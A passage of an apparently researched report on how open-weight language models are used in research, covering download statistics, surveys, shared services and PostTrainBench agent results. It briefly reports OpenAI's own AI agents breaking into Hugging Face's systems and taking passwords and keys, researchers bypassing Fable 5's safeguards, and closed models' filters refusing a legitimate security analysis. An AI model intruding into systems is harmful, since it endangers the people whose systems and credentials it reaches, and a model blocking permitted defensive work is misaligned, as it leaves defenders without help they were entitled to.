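Missing data makes the most recent figures uncertain. The database often lacks authors' affiliations, especially for new articles about Chinese models. Even after Dunivin recovered many affiliations from authors' profiles, the country was known for only 39.5% of the 2026 articles that used only Qwen. Articles without a known country were excluded from the calculation, and they used open models unusually often. This is probably the main reason the open-weight share for 2026 is 35.8% among articles with a known country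 but 44.0% overall.

The odds ratio is less affected than the percentages because open-weight articles are missing from both groups. In 2026, 56.0% of open-weight articles by authors with Chinese names had a known country, compared with 72.4% of closed-model articles. For authors with other names, the figures were 67.2% and 81.4%. If names are a fair guide to where institutions are located, gaps of this size would lower the ratio by only about 6%. The 37.1% and 9.2% are less reliable. Both are probably too low, and the difference between them depends on whether the missing Qwen articles came mostly from China.

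Growth also came from outside China. Between 2023 and 2026, the open-weight share in the sample rose by 23.1 percentage points. Articles from Chinese institutions contributed 10.2 points, articles by authors with Chinese names elsewhere contributed 3.7, and articles with no visible link to China contributed 9.2, or about 40% of the growth. The missing affiliations affect this estimate too.

### Smaller models than the leading ones

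Researchers mostly work with models much smaller than the largest. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* compares the average size of the foundation models scientists adopted with that of the models developers were building. In 2015, the adopted models were 5.4 times larger than those being built. By 2024, scientists had moved to bigger models, but those being built were 6.9 times larger than the ones they adopted. Most of the models Miller and colleagues looked at had 7 to 70 billion weights and could run on one graphics processor or a small group of them.

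This fits the idea that computing power limits researchers, but doesn't prove it. A group that labels interview answers may have tested a large model and found it no better. To learn whether researchers lack computing power or don't need more, someone would have to ask them which model they would use if computing were free, or give them the computing and see whether they switched.

The same analysis finds that open-weight models dominate in science, while Dunivin finds GPT ahead in 2026. These findings are compatible because the earlier analysis covers foundation models in general and goes back to 2015, years before ChatGPT, while Dunivin counts only language models from 2023 onwards.

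### What people download

Hugging Face publishes a download count for every model it hosts, which makes its site, the Hub, the largest public record of interest in open models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had 13 million users in 2025. By August 2026, the Hub held 2.96 million public model repositories (folders for a model's files), according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the company's mid-year report.

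Very few of these models get much use. The most popular 1.5% of repositories, about 44,000, account for 99.2% of all downloads. The summary also reports that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Hugging Face's March report put that share at about half, so the two reports probably counted differently.

Small models also account for most downloads. Models with fewer than 1 billion weights make up 83% of all downloads to date, and models with more than 100 billion make up 1%. Most of the small models work very differently from chatbots. An extreme example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so software can find sentences with a similar meaning. People and programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026, or about 85 times a second.

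Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, excluding embedding models and image generators. In their data, models below 10 billion weights account for about 75% of downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion alone account for 34%. A model of that size fits on a gaming card at reduced precision. These figures are a better guide to which language models people try to run than the 83%, which mostly reflects search and classification software.

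Lambert and Brand's data also show that Qwen accounts for 44% of downloads of models below 10 billion weights, and DeepSeek for 47% of downloads of those above 250 billion. Across all sizes, Qwen models had reached 942 million downloads by March 2026 and Llama models 476 million. DeepSeek had overtaken Mistral two months earlier, with 128 million. The fully open models that Ai2 builds for researchers had 14.8 million.

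Company figures can be far higher. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, apparently the company's own figure. That is more than three times Lambert and Brand's count for Qwen over more than two years. Lambert and Brand include only selected models and removed suspicious jumps from the older data, which may explain much of the difference. Numbers from these different counts are not comparable.

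### Why a download is not a user

A request for a model's files can add to its download count whether it comes from a person or a program. Software companies often run automatic tests that download a new copy of a model each time a programmer changes the code. A team that runs fifty of these tests a day could add about 18,000 downloads a year without adding any users. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests only for selected files, so that downloading a model split into many parts doesn't count as many downloads. But the published totals still include automated requests and repeated requests from the same user.

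Large models can have far more downloads than users. DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million downloads by May 2026, and it needs at least five 80 GB processors even at 4 bits per weight. If each download belonged to a different group and all the groups ran the model at the same time, they would need at least 124 million processors. Some people must have downloaded it repeatedly, or downloaded it and never run it.

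Download counts can also understate how many people use a model. A university can download a model once and offer it to thousands of staff and students, and a hosting company can serve users worldwide from one stored copy. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from ModelScope, a similar site that Chinese users may use instead.

A single copy of a model can matter more than download statistics show. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the task. The staff finished the work with a quantised copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines, as The AI Wire reports. That copy would account for at most one request in the download statistics.

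Lambert and Brand accept that downloads are a poor measure of active use, but argue that other data show the same trends. This is true of the shift from American to Chinese models, but less so of particular model families. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, DeepSeek accounted for 31% of the tokens processed by the ten most used open models in January 2026, and Xiaomi for 27%. Xiaomi's share came from a model released only a month before, with no comparable rise in downloads, and Qwen, which leads in downloads, did not lead on OpenRouter. People who rent large models by the token seem to use them for different purposes than people who download small ones.

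The published country figures are also easy to misread. When Hugging Face reports that Chinese models received 41% of downloads over a year, it is referring to the developer's country, and the people downloading them could be anywhere. The company adds, though, that people tend to use models from their own region most, which agrees with Dunivin's results. To determine who gains from open weights, it would be far more useful to know each user's location and type of institution than the model's country of origin.

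### Derivatives and the people who repackage models

A derivative is a model that someone has made from an existing one, for example by fine-tuning or compressing it, and then uploaded. Making a derivative usually takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are better evidence than downloads that people are working with the weights. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen's total is 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. People uploaded 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026.

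The number of Qwen derivatives also depends on the definition. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 by a strict definition and more than 200,000 when it included every model with Qwen in its tags. Alibaba claims over 300,000.

Many derivatives contain no new training. GGUF is a file format for running models, usually quantised ones, on ordinary computers. The Hub holds 28,531 GGUF versions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54. Volunteers and small companies made the rest, often with an automatic conversion program. One of them, Unsloth, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub.

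Lambert and Brand exclude such conversions and anything downloaded five times or fewer. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. The filtered series still has a spike in June 2024, which they attribute mostly to spam.

Model users increasingly rely on people who repackage models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) released the Hugging Face Hub's weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face uses their research to show that models from independent developers rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Much of these developers' work involves compressing and adapting large companies' models.

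The growth in GGUF repositories is the clearest sign in the download data that people can use a model without the skill needed to prepare it. Someone who understands quantisation compresses the model once, and thousands of people who don't understand it can then run the model on a laptop. Over seven months of 2026, the number of repositories marked as GGUF, a file format often used for these compressed models, grew by 464%, compared with 16% for those that use the transformers library. This suggests strong demand for models that are easy to run, though a few automated accounts could have produced a good part of the growth. A sociologist who downloads a stranger's 4-bit version is relying on that person's compression choices, which may change the labels the model assigns.

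### Downloads by coding agents

Some of the Hub's traffic now comes from coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which can search for a model, download it and write the program that runs it. Hugging Face has begun to publish data on this traffic. Claude Code's share of agent traffic was 67.8% in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. Agents that the dataset does not yet name accounted for nearly a quarter in July.

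The AI Wire takes these swings to mean that no product has secured the market. They may also mean that a few heavy users, each running many agents at once, can change the totals. All the figures are shares of agent traffic, so they don't show how large that traffic is compared with the rest of the site's traffic.

AI agents make downloads even harder to interpret. An agent that fails to start a model may download it again or try three others, adding several downloads but no working project. An agent may also download a model for a biologist who has never used a terminal and is setting one up for the first time. Such newcomers matter for the question of access, but download counts do not distinguish them from automated tests.

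### Whether open weights brought new people into research

Miller and colleagues, Dunivin, Hugging Face, and Lambert and Brand all measure the use of open-weight models, but none of them tests whether releasing a model brought in institutions, countries or poorly funded groups that had not done this kind of research before. This is the main gap in these records, because use can rise without any newcomers. Suppose the same 100 groups published papers using language models in 2023 and in 2026. If 13 of them used an open model in the first year and 36 in the second, the open-weight share would rise about as much as it did in Dunivin's sample, but all 23 additional users would have switched from a closed model.

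Some newcomers probably did enter the field. Nearly 29% of the articles in Dunivin's three-and-a-half-year period appeared in the last six months, and researchers already in the field are unlikely to have written them all. But the growth began with ChatGPT, and more than half of the 2026 articles that used a single model family still relied on closed models. An easy-to-use website may have brought in more newcomers than free weights did. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* also examines disparities in usage, which could show which groups are left out but not, by themselves, whether a particular release enabled anyone new to take part.

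Newcomers may be the researchers whose affiliations are most often missing. Dunivin recovered many institutions from database profiles built from researchers' earlier publications. First-time authors have almost no profile, so this method is most likely to miss them. Dunivin suggests that the gaps in 2026 probably reflect many new Chinese researchers entering the field, but adds that the way the database collects records could also be the cause. If the gaps do reflect new researchers, the articles missing from the analysis would be the most informative about access.

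A direct test would count how many institutions published their first paper using language models before and after a major open-weight release. It would need to compare them with institutions that started with closed models in the same months, because chatbots, courses and cheaper processors were also attracting people throughout. It should also record where each new institution appears in the author list, because a small college gains less from a middle position on a Stanford paper than from leading the work itself.

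Comparing languages could give cleaner evidence of a release's effect. When a new open-weight model is the first to handle Amharic well, groups that study Amharic texts gain a tool that groups studying French texts already had. If the number of institutions publishing research on Amharic texts then grew faster than the number publishing on French, or on a language the model still handled badly, the release would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to check that no closed model had started to handle Amharic well at the same time.

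## Surveys and case reports: what helps and what stops users

Download counts don't show why a project failed, so finding out means asking the people who tried. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran a large survey of software developers with SlashData in May 2026. Surveys of academics who work on AI are smaller and mostly about hardware. Case reports give a better idea of what else people needed.

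### Developers who try open models

SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* covers 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. Mozilla's announcement mentions more than 950 developers, which probably refers to the 954 professionals among them. Of the full sample, 79% used open models, 71% used closed models, and half used both. But only 51% of open-model users ran them in a live product or service, compared with 63% of closed-model users. The gap was smaller at the pilot stage, 60% against 65%, which suggests that open models fall behind mainly between pilot and production.

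Among the professionals, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% in businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% in those with more than 1,000. For open models it rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData argues that if money or in-house expertise were the obstacle, large companies would have a much higher production rate than small ones for open models too. It concludes that open models lack hosting, upgrade paths and other supporting tools.

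The argument is reasonable but not decisive. A large company may employ hundreds of engineers and still have nobody who has kept a language model running for a year. This hardly matters with a closed model, because the developer's staff do that work. The flat line could reflect a shortage of one skill that companies can't quickly buy, which is roughly what Cohen and Levinthal would expect. Large companies may also attempt harder projects. The small businesses are probably the closest comparison for a research group, and among them open and closed models reached production about equally often.

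Mozilla also compared the difficulties named by developers who had stopped using open models with those named by developers who still used them. Cost, the most common complaint overall, came up about equally often in both groups, as did compliance. Those who had stopped named operational problems more often, and Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* reports that the groups differed most on maintenance and integration with existing systems.

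Some of the other answers relate more directly to skill. Among developers, 18% had difficulty evaluating or comparing models, and 17% said that documentation or learning resources were insufficient. Another answer, that the models' performance was inadequate, was also given by 17%. Lack of specialised support was a problem for 31% of developers in South Asia but only 16% in North America. There were about 200 respondents in South Asia and 280 in North America, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

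Outside help also seems to matter. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, cites the first edition of Mozilla's study, in which AI projects reached production 67% of the time when an established vendor helped and 33% when an organisation worked alone. These figures cover AI projects in general, and companies that can afford a vendor probably have other advantages.

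Mozilla's findings concern developers putting models into production, which is not usually a goal of research. A product has to stay secure and keep running for years, while a labelling project may need its model for six weeks. Maintenance should therefore be less of a problem for researchers than for developers, but evaluation should be a bigger one, because wrong labels can invalidate a research result. Mozilla also campaigns for open AI, and its announcement urges readers to be "owners, not renters" and to help build the missing infrastructure. The finding that tools are the obstacle supports that campaign. The low production rate for open models supports it less, which makes that figure easier to believe.

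### Academics and their processors

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academic AI researchers in April 2024 what computing equipment they could use for experiments. Fifty people from 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them doctoral students. They could typically use four graphics processors for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their institution's computing at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a processor, and 41% could not spread a job over several machines. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was looking forward to a national system with 10,000 H100 processors.

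Between 70% and 80% of the respondents used their processors for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones, and 57% for analysing models. Only 17% pretrained models, all with fewer than 1 billion weights. Most wanted to run more expensive experiments than they could.

Others have relied heavily on Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, but it had only fifty respondents. The team found them through word of mouth, Twitter and university Slack channels, which may have attracted people with a complaint. Even in a random sample of this size, the 85% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, evidently still cite the same survey on the state of academic hardware. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) states that 66% of scientists rate their computing at three out of five or lower and that 10% have the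 most advanced hardware. Both figures match Khandelwal and colleagues' results, so they probably come from the same survey.

In a larger survey the following year, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 229 first authors about 312 papers. Most projects used between one and eight processors. The typical project had four contributors and took about four months. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the authors' answers with the number of processors stated in the paper. In 46% of these cases, the authors had used more processors than the paper stated, sometimes for experiments they left out. Published figures therefore tend to understate how many processors a newcomer would need.

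Hao and colleagues also analysed thousands of conference papers and found that those using more computing power tended to have more citations, although the link was modest when they measured computing power by the number of processors. Better-known groups have more of both, so this doesn't prove that computing power caused the extra citations. The survey also has a large gap on access, because it included only people who had finished a paper. It missed anyone who gave up because they lacked hardware or couldn't get the software to work.

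An earlier survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found that access to computing hardware was already unequal among people who study language processing. Of those who reported their hardware, 62% had fewer than eight processors, while 15 people had more than 100 each and together had 86% of all the processors in the sample. Yet researchers at small companies, who were among those with the least equipment, reported the fewest problems running experiments. They may have chosen more modest experiments or been better at getting results from what they had.

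Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much the second explanation could matter. They worked out how long it would take to train Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion weights whose developers had used 64 processors for three days. On four 80 GB processors, training would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best combination of standard memory and speed settings. On average, the best combination was 2.3 times as fast as the median one and 4.7 times as fast as the worst. A group that chooses good settings can therefore gain about as much speed as it would from doubling its hardware. They also published the program that searches for good settings, so a beginner can now get much of this benefit without understanding each setting.

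### Thin evidence on skills

There is little evidence on academics' skills. No large survey appears to have measured whether researchers across disciplines can run, fine-tune or examine an open-weight model, either by asking them or by testing them.

The closest survey evidence on what stops users comes from the publisher Wiley, which surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025. Research Information's *Researchers' AI expectations undergo "significant reality check"* summarises the results. A lack of guidelines and training was a main barrier to using AI more for 57% of researchers, and only 41% felt that their organisation supported them adequately. These answers cover AI tools of every kind, not just open-weight models, and 70% of the researchers used a freely accessible tool. The survey also measures only the gaps that researchers notice. For example, a researcher may be satisfied with their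 training and not notice that their labels are wrong more often for tenants than for homeowners.

An older survey of AI researchers, described in an interview on AIhub, compared skill with computing power. Respondents named talent as the main reason their most significant projects succeeded. When they had to change their plans, the cause was more often a shortage of talent or data than of computing power. But many respondents worked in companies, and the survey predates the current models. "Talent" also includes the ability to invent new methods, which most users of a downloaded model don't need.

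People without hardware often lack the skill to use it because they have had nothing to practise on. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) quotes a junior developer who missed a deadline because they had never worked with graphics processors in a real setting. Students there learned machine learning largely as formulas. This lack of practice is one possible cause of the correlation between hardware and skill in the earlier example of 1,000 research groups. It also suggests that a country short of processors will be short of people who can use the next ones it buys.

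The University of Memphis had the opposite problem when it opened iTiger, a cluster of graphics processors, in 2024. *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (2025) explains that students at leading research universities learn to use such machines through ordinary projects, while students at regional ones seldom see them. The university evidently did not expect access alone to attract users, so it gave researchers seed funding to develop applications and encouraged instructors to use the cluster for homework and final-year projects.

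The pattern is similar nationally. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The current national programme quickly approves small requests suited to a first project, so the price of processors can't be the whole explanation. Allen and Taufer ask whether researchers elsewhere know how to use these resources, but stress that people with heavy teaching loads have no time to apply. They call for surveys and interviews to find out.

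### Shared services

The City University of New York (CUNY) provides access to open-weight models without running them itself. Its CUNY AI Lab offers applications built on these models to students, faculty and staff across 25 campuses, which have about 225,000 degree-seeking students. The lab buys access from hosting services it has vetted, and can change hosts without changing models. In July 2026 its main models cost between $0.87 and $4.40 per million output tokens, while leading closed models cost between $12 and $30. One dollar per student would buy each student about 227,000 output tokens from GLM-5.2 but only 33,000 from GPT-5.5, ignoring the charge for input.

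A few staff members supply most of the technical skill. They compare models, vet hosts and keep the applications working, so a historian needs only to write instructions and judge the answers. Users can't examine or change the weights, so the arrangement widens access to using models but not to studying them. Some of the obstacles are administrative. One of the lab's applications still runs on Claude because the lab hasn't finished its procurement process. The lab acknowledges that no benchmark shows whether open models are as useful as closed ones across the whole range of university work. Its published account covers prices and test scores but not what people achieved.

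The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the public service that runs NNsight programs for researchers who want to study a model's internals. A team led by Northeastern University operates it with about $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. Its early users could examine the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights and doesn't fit on an ordinary eight-processor server at full precision. NDIF removes the cost of the machine, but users still need the programming skills and experimental judgement to do this research.

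A European counterpart works with the same programs. *eDIF* (2025), its feasibility study, describes a cluster at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany and a pilot with 16 researchers from several countries. The researchers recorded and altered intermediate values in models ranging from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. They liked working remotely, but large sets of recorded values took a long time to download and some runs stopped before finishing. It is encouraging that a small applied university could host such a service. However, the participants already wanted to study model internals, so the pilot shows that the service helps people with that interest, but not that it creates interest in others.

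### Olmo and the reproductions of DeepSeek-R1

Researchers who need to trace a model's behaviour to its training data can use Ai2's fully open Olmo models. Ai2 lists several projects besides the work on paraphrased test questions. A group at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo's weights, internal values and training data to study demographic bias in clinical uses and to check whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Another group from the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and the MD Anderson Cancer Center studied how models reason about drug names, using Olmo 3 with infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections that Ai2 also provides.

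Without infini-gram, each group would have needed its own way to search trillions of words. Even with it, the groups needed substantial skills, and not only in computing. They had to know which drug names are easily confused and which patients a biased answer would harm. These examples are good evidence that full openness lets researchers answer new questions. They are weak evidence that it brings in new kinds of institutions, because Ai2 chose them to promote its models and they come from well-known research institutions.

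The clearest case of small groups catching up with a well-funded laboratory came in early 2025. DeepSeek had just published R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and explained how it had trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program checks which are correct, and training makes the correct ones more likely. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and it began to check and correct its own work without having been shown examples of good reasoning.

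Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released a miniature version called TinyZero. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and it learned to try alternatives and check them. They put the cost at less than $30. A version with half a billion weights only guessed. At the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Junxian He's group got a similar effect in mathematics by training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 8,000 problems. That took 32 processors about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $3,500 at $3 per processor per hour.

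These groups could work so quickly because Alibaba had released the weights, DeepSeek had described the method, and other programmers had published software for reinforcement learning. But they were also experienced researchers from strong computer science departments, who knew how to choose a task with checkable answers and how to tell a failing run from a slow one. The $30 covers only the processor time for a successful run and leaves out salaries and the researchers' years of training.

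Interpreting the results was harder than producing them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with rewards handed out at random. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards went to correct answers. Random rewards did not produce such gains in Llama or Olmo models, so much of Qwen's improvement seems to have come from drawing out habits it had already learned in its initial training. A student who tested a new training method only on Qwen could easily credit the method with this effect. Open weights made this mistake easy to make, but also easy to discover, since Shao and colleagues could run the same test on several families of models.

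### When closed access failed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable models, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, wherever they lived (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone but left its older models running. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

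The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic objected that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. Research groups that used Fable 5 had no say in the order. A group that started an experiment on 10 June had to stop for 19 days or continue with a different model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the service returned with a stricter filter, which also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the filter blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Researchers studying how well Fable 5 writes code would therefore have to record which model produced each answer, and would find it hard to compare results from before and after the interruption.

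Open weights would have only partly protected such a group. Anyone who had downloaded a model could have kept using the same version, but no open model matched Fable 5 at the time, not even GLM-5.2, which came out that month. Opus 4.8 was also still available for work that didn't need the strongest model. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that the episode made some technology companies more interested in open models. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The order came in mid-June, so most of that fall must have had other causes, such as price.

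After AI agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyze the attack because the closed models available to it would not do the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required submitting real attack commands from a log of more than 17,000 actions, and that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Citing the broadcaster CNBC, Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* names Fable 5 as one of the models the staff tried. With GLM-5.2, the staff finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, and kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log from leaving the company.

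This is strong evidence that a local model can do something useful that a stronger closed model won't, but it is poor evidence about access for beginners, because Hugging Face had security staff who could distinguish real damage from decoys, engineers who run models professionally, and enough hardware for a very large one. A small college would struggle to follow the company's advice to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident. Hugging Face also earns its money from open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already opposed restricting them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

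Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. The block was also temporary. The attacking agents turned out to be OpenAI's own, and CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users access for security work. A university group that studies malicious software could apply for similar access in advance, but the provider would decide whether to grant it, and an attack might happen before then.

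### OpenAI's offer to academics

Developers of closed models can also widen access by offering them for free. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced free use of its leading models for 10,000 researchers that summer and 100,000 through 2027. Participants get ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex with higher usage limits, and OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default. The company also offers courses for different levels of experience and provides specialists who help researchers fit the tools into their work. A model download doesn't come with this kind of training and support, which the Wiley survey suggests many researchers want.

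The eligibility rules favour people who are already well placed. Applicants must belong to a recognised, degree-granting college or university with a high level of research activity, and must describe their current research and how they plan to use the models. OpenAI evidently allows exceptions, since one of the first institutions to get access was the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which grants no degrees. An approved researcher can invite up to four collaborators from the same institution, each of whom counts towards the total of 100,000 accounts. If every approved researcher invited four, the accounts would serve 20,000 groups.

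A doctoral student can benefit if their institution qualifies and a supervisor invites them, but a lecturer at a teaching college or an independent scholar probably can't. According to an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, students and early-career researchers are the most likely to be shut out of the best closed models and the first to notice that open ones have become good enough.

OpenAI's offer is probably more useful than any open-weight model to someone who qualifies and needs help with a proof or a data analysis, because OpenAI's models are stronger and the offer includes training. It is much less useful to a group that wants to study how a model works or repeat its own measurements in five years, because OpenAI keeps the weights and decides when to retire each version. The lecturer at the teaching college can still download Qwen, or pay a host to run GLM-5.2, without an OpenAI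 account.

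## Tests of AI agents that adapt open-weight models

A lecturer who downloads Qwen still has to get it running, and may also need to fine-tune it and check the result. An AI agent with a terminal and web search can now do much of that work. If agents could do all of it, a research group without an engineer would gain far more from open weights.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether AI agents can adapt open-weight models. It covers post-training, the training that turns a base model into a useful assistant or specialist.

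### The task

Each agent gets a base model, a target test, one H100 processor with internet access, and ten hours. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended method, and nobody answers its questions. At the end it must hand in a trained version of the same model. It can run the target test as often as it likes, but it may not train on the test's questions or answers or change the scoring program. There are 28 tasks, which pair each of four base models with each of seven tests. The models have 1.7 to 4 billion weights (two are from Qwen, and the others are SmolLM3 and Gemma 3).

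This covers much of what a beginner finds hard, such as choosing training data and fixing software errors, but it leaves out work that researchers have to do first. PostTrainBench provides the test and a working scoring program, and a higher score is better by definition. The group studying letters about housing plans would have to write its codebook and label some letters by hand before an agent could start.

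### What the score rewards

The overall score is a weighted average of the seven test scores. The weight of each test is *w* = 1 / (*m* − *b*), where *m* is the average score of the makers' own finished versions of the models and *b* is the average score of the base models before any further training. Rank and colleagues then scale the weights so that they add up to 1.

A test therefore counts for more if the makers' own training raised the model's score on it by fewer points. One point on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, counts about three times as much as one point on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. Raising the score on any one test from the untrained level to the makers' level adds the same 6.2 points to the overall score, because a larger gap gets a smaller weight. Doing so on all seven tests would lift the overall score from 7.5% to 51.1%.

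The table applies the weights to Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the first results.

| Test | Untrained | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Makers' versions | Weight | Points gained overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 0.227 | 0.7 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 0.090 | 0.6 |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 0.075 | 5.6 |
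| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 0.225 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 0.094 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 0.184 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 0.106 | 1.3 |

More than a third of the gain came from function calling, where answers must follow an exact format. Another quarter came from GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score 25%. The untrained models scored well below that, probably because they often failed to give an answer in the required form. A model could get nearly all of the GPQA gain by learning to pick a letter, without learning any science.

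### First results

Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% overall, closing about 36% of the gap between the untrained models and the makers' versions. But the untrained models scored 18.1% when Rank and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt. Prompting alone achieved two-thirds of the best agent's gain, so a researcher should try it before asking an agent to train anything. It won't always be enough, since the untrained models scored only 1.7% on function calling even with examples.

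Agents outperformed the models' makers on a few narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent also trained SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84% for its maker's version. In another run, Gemma 3 reached 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for Google's version. The makers used far more computing power, but they were training general assistants, while each agent only had to raise a model's score on one test. Research groups often need a model to do only one thing well.

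The results depended heavily on the agent. The best open-weight agent, GLM-5, scored 13.9%, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7.2%, slightly worse than no training. The program used to run the model also mattered. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own program but only 7.7% in OpenCode, a free alternative. A beginner who happened to pair that model with OpenCode would have gained almost nothing and might have concluded that the base model couldn't be improved.

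### One run, step by step

Rank and colleagues published a shortened record of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma 3 to write code. Each step used a different skill:

1. Measuring the starting point: the agent checked the clock and the processor, then ran 20 test problems. The untrained model solved none.
2. Choosing data and a method: it searched the web for a collection of programming exercises and wrote a program to fine-tune the model with LoRA.
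3. Keeping the test clean: the program discarded any exercise containing one of more than 70 function names from the test.
4. Estimating the running time: the agent set the program to go through 203,178 examples twice. After 5 hours and 43 minutes the job was 38% complete and ran into a time limit.
5. Replanning: it cut the training to one pass through 20,000 examples, which finished.
6. Finding a fault: the trained model would not load. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs an extra settings file because it also handles images, and fetched the file. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
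7. Using the remaining time: it trained on 30,000 examples, twice through, and the model solved 37.3%.

The agent's API fees came to $4.62. At $3 an hour, 9 hours and 20 minutes on the processor would add $28.

An experienced engineer would have done better at the fourth step. At the recorded speed, the first job needed about 15 hours, and the agent had ten. Timing the job's first hundred steps would have revealed this within minutes. Still, the agent recovered on its own from a mistake that might have ended a beginner's project.

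The improvement is real. Gemma 3 solved only 0.5% of these problems when given examples in the prompt, so the training must account for nearly all of the gain. The exact figure is less certain, because the margin of error with 150 problems is about 8 percentage points and the agent used the test itself to compare its attempts, which tends to favour one that scored well by chance.

### Results in late 2026

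Agents have improved quickly since then. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* already reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. In July, the benchmark's team released version 1.1, which has stronger protection against cheating. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes several official version 1.1 results alongside results from its own runs.

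| Agent | Weights | Official score, version 1.1 | Score in Gao and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 33.8% | |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 28.6% | |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 27.2% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | | 36.4% |
| RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B | Open | | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | | 29.5% |
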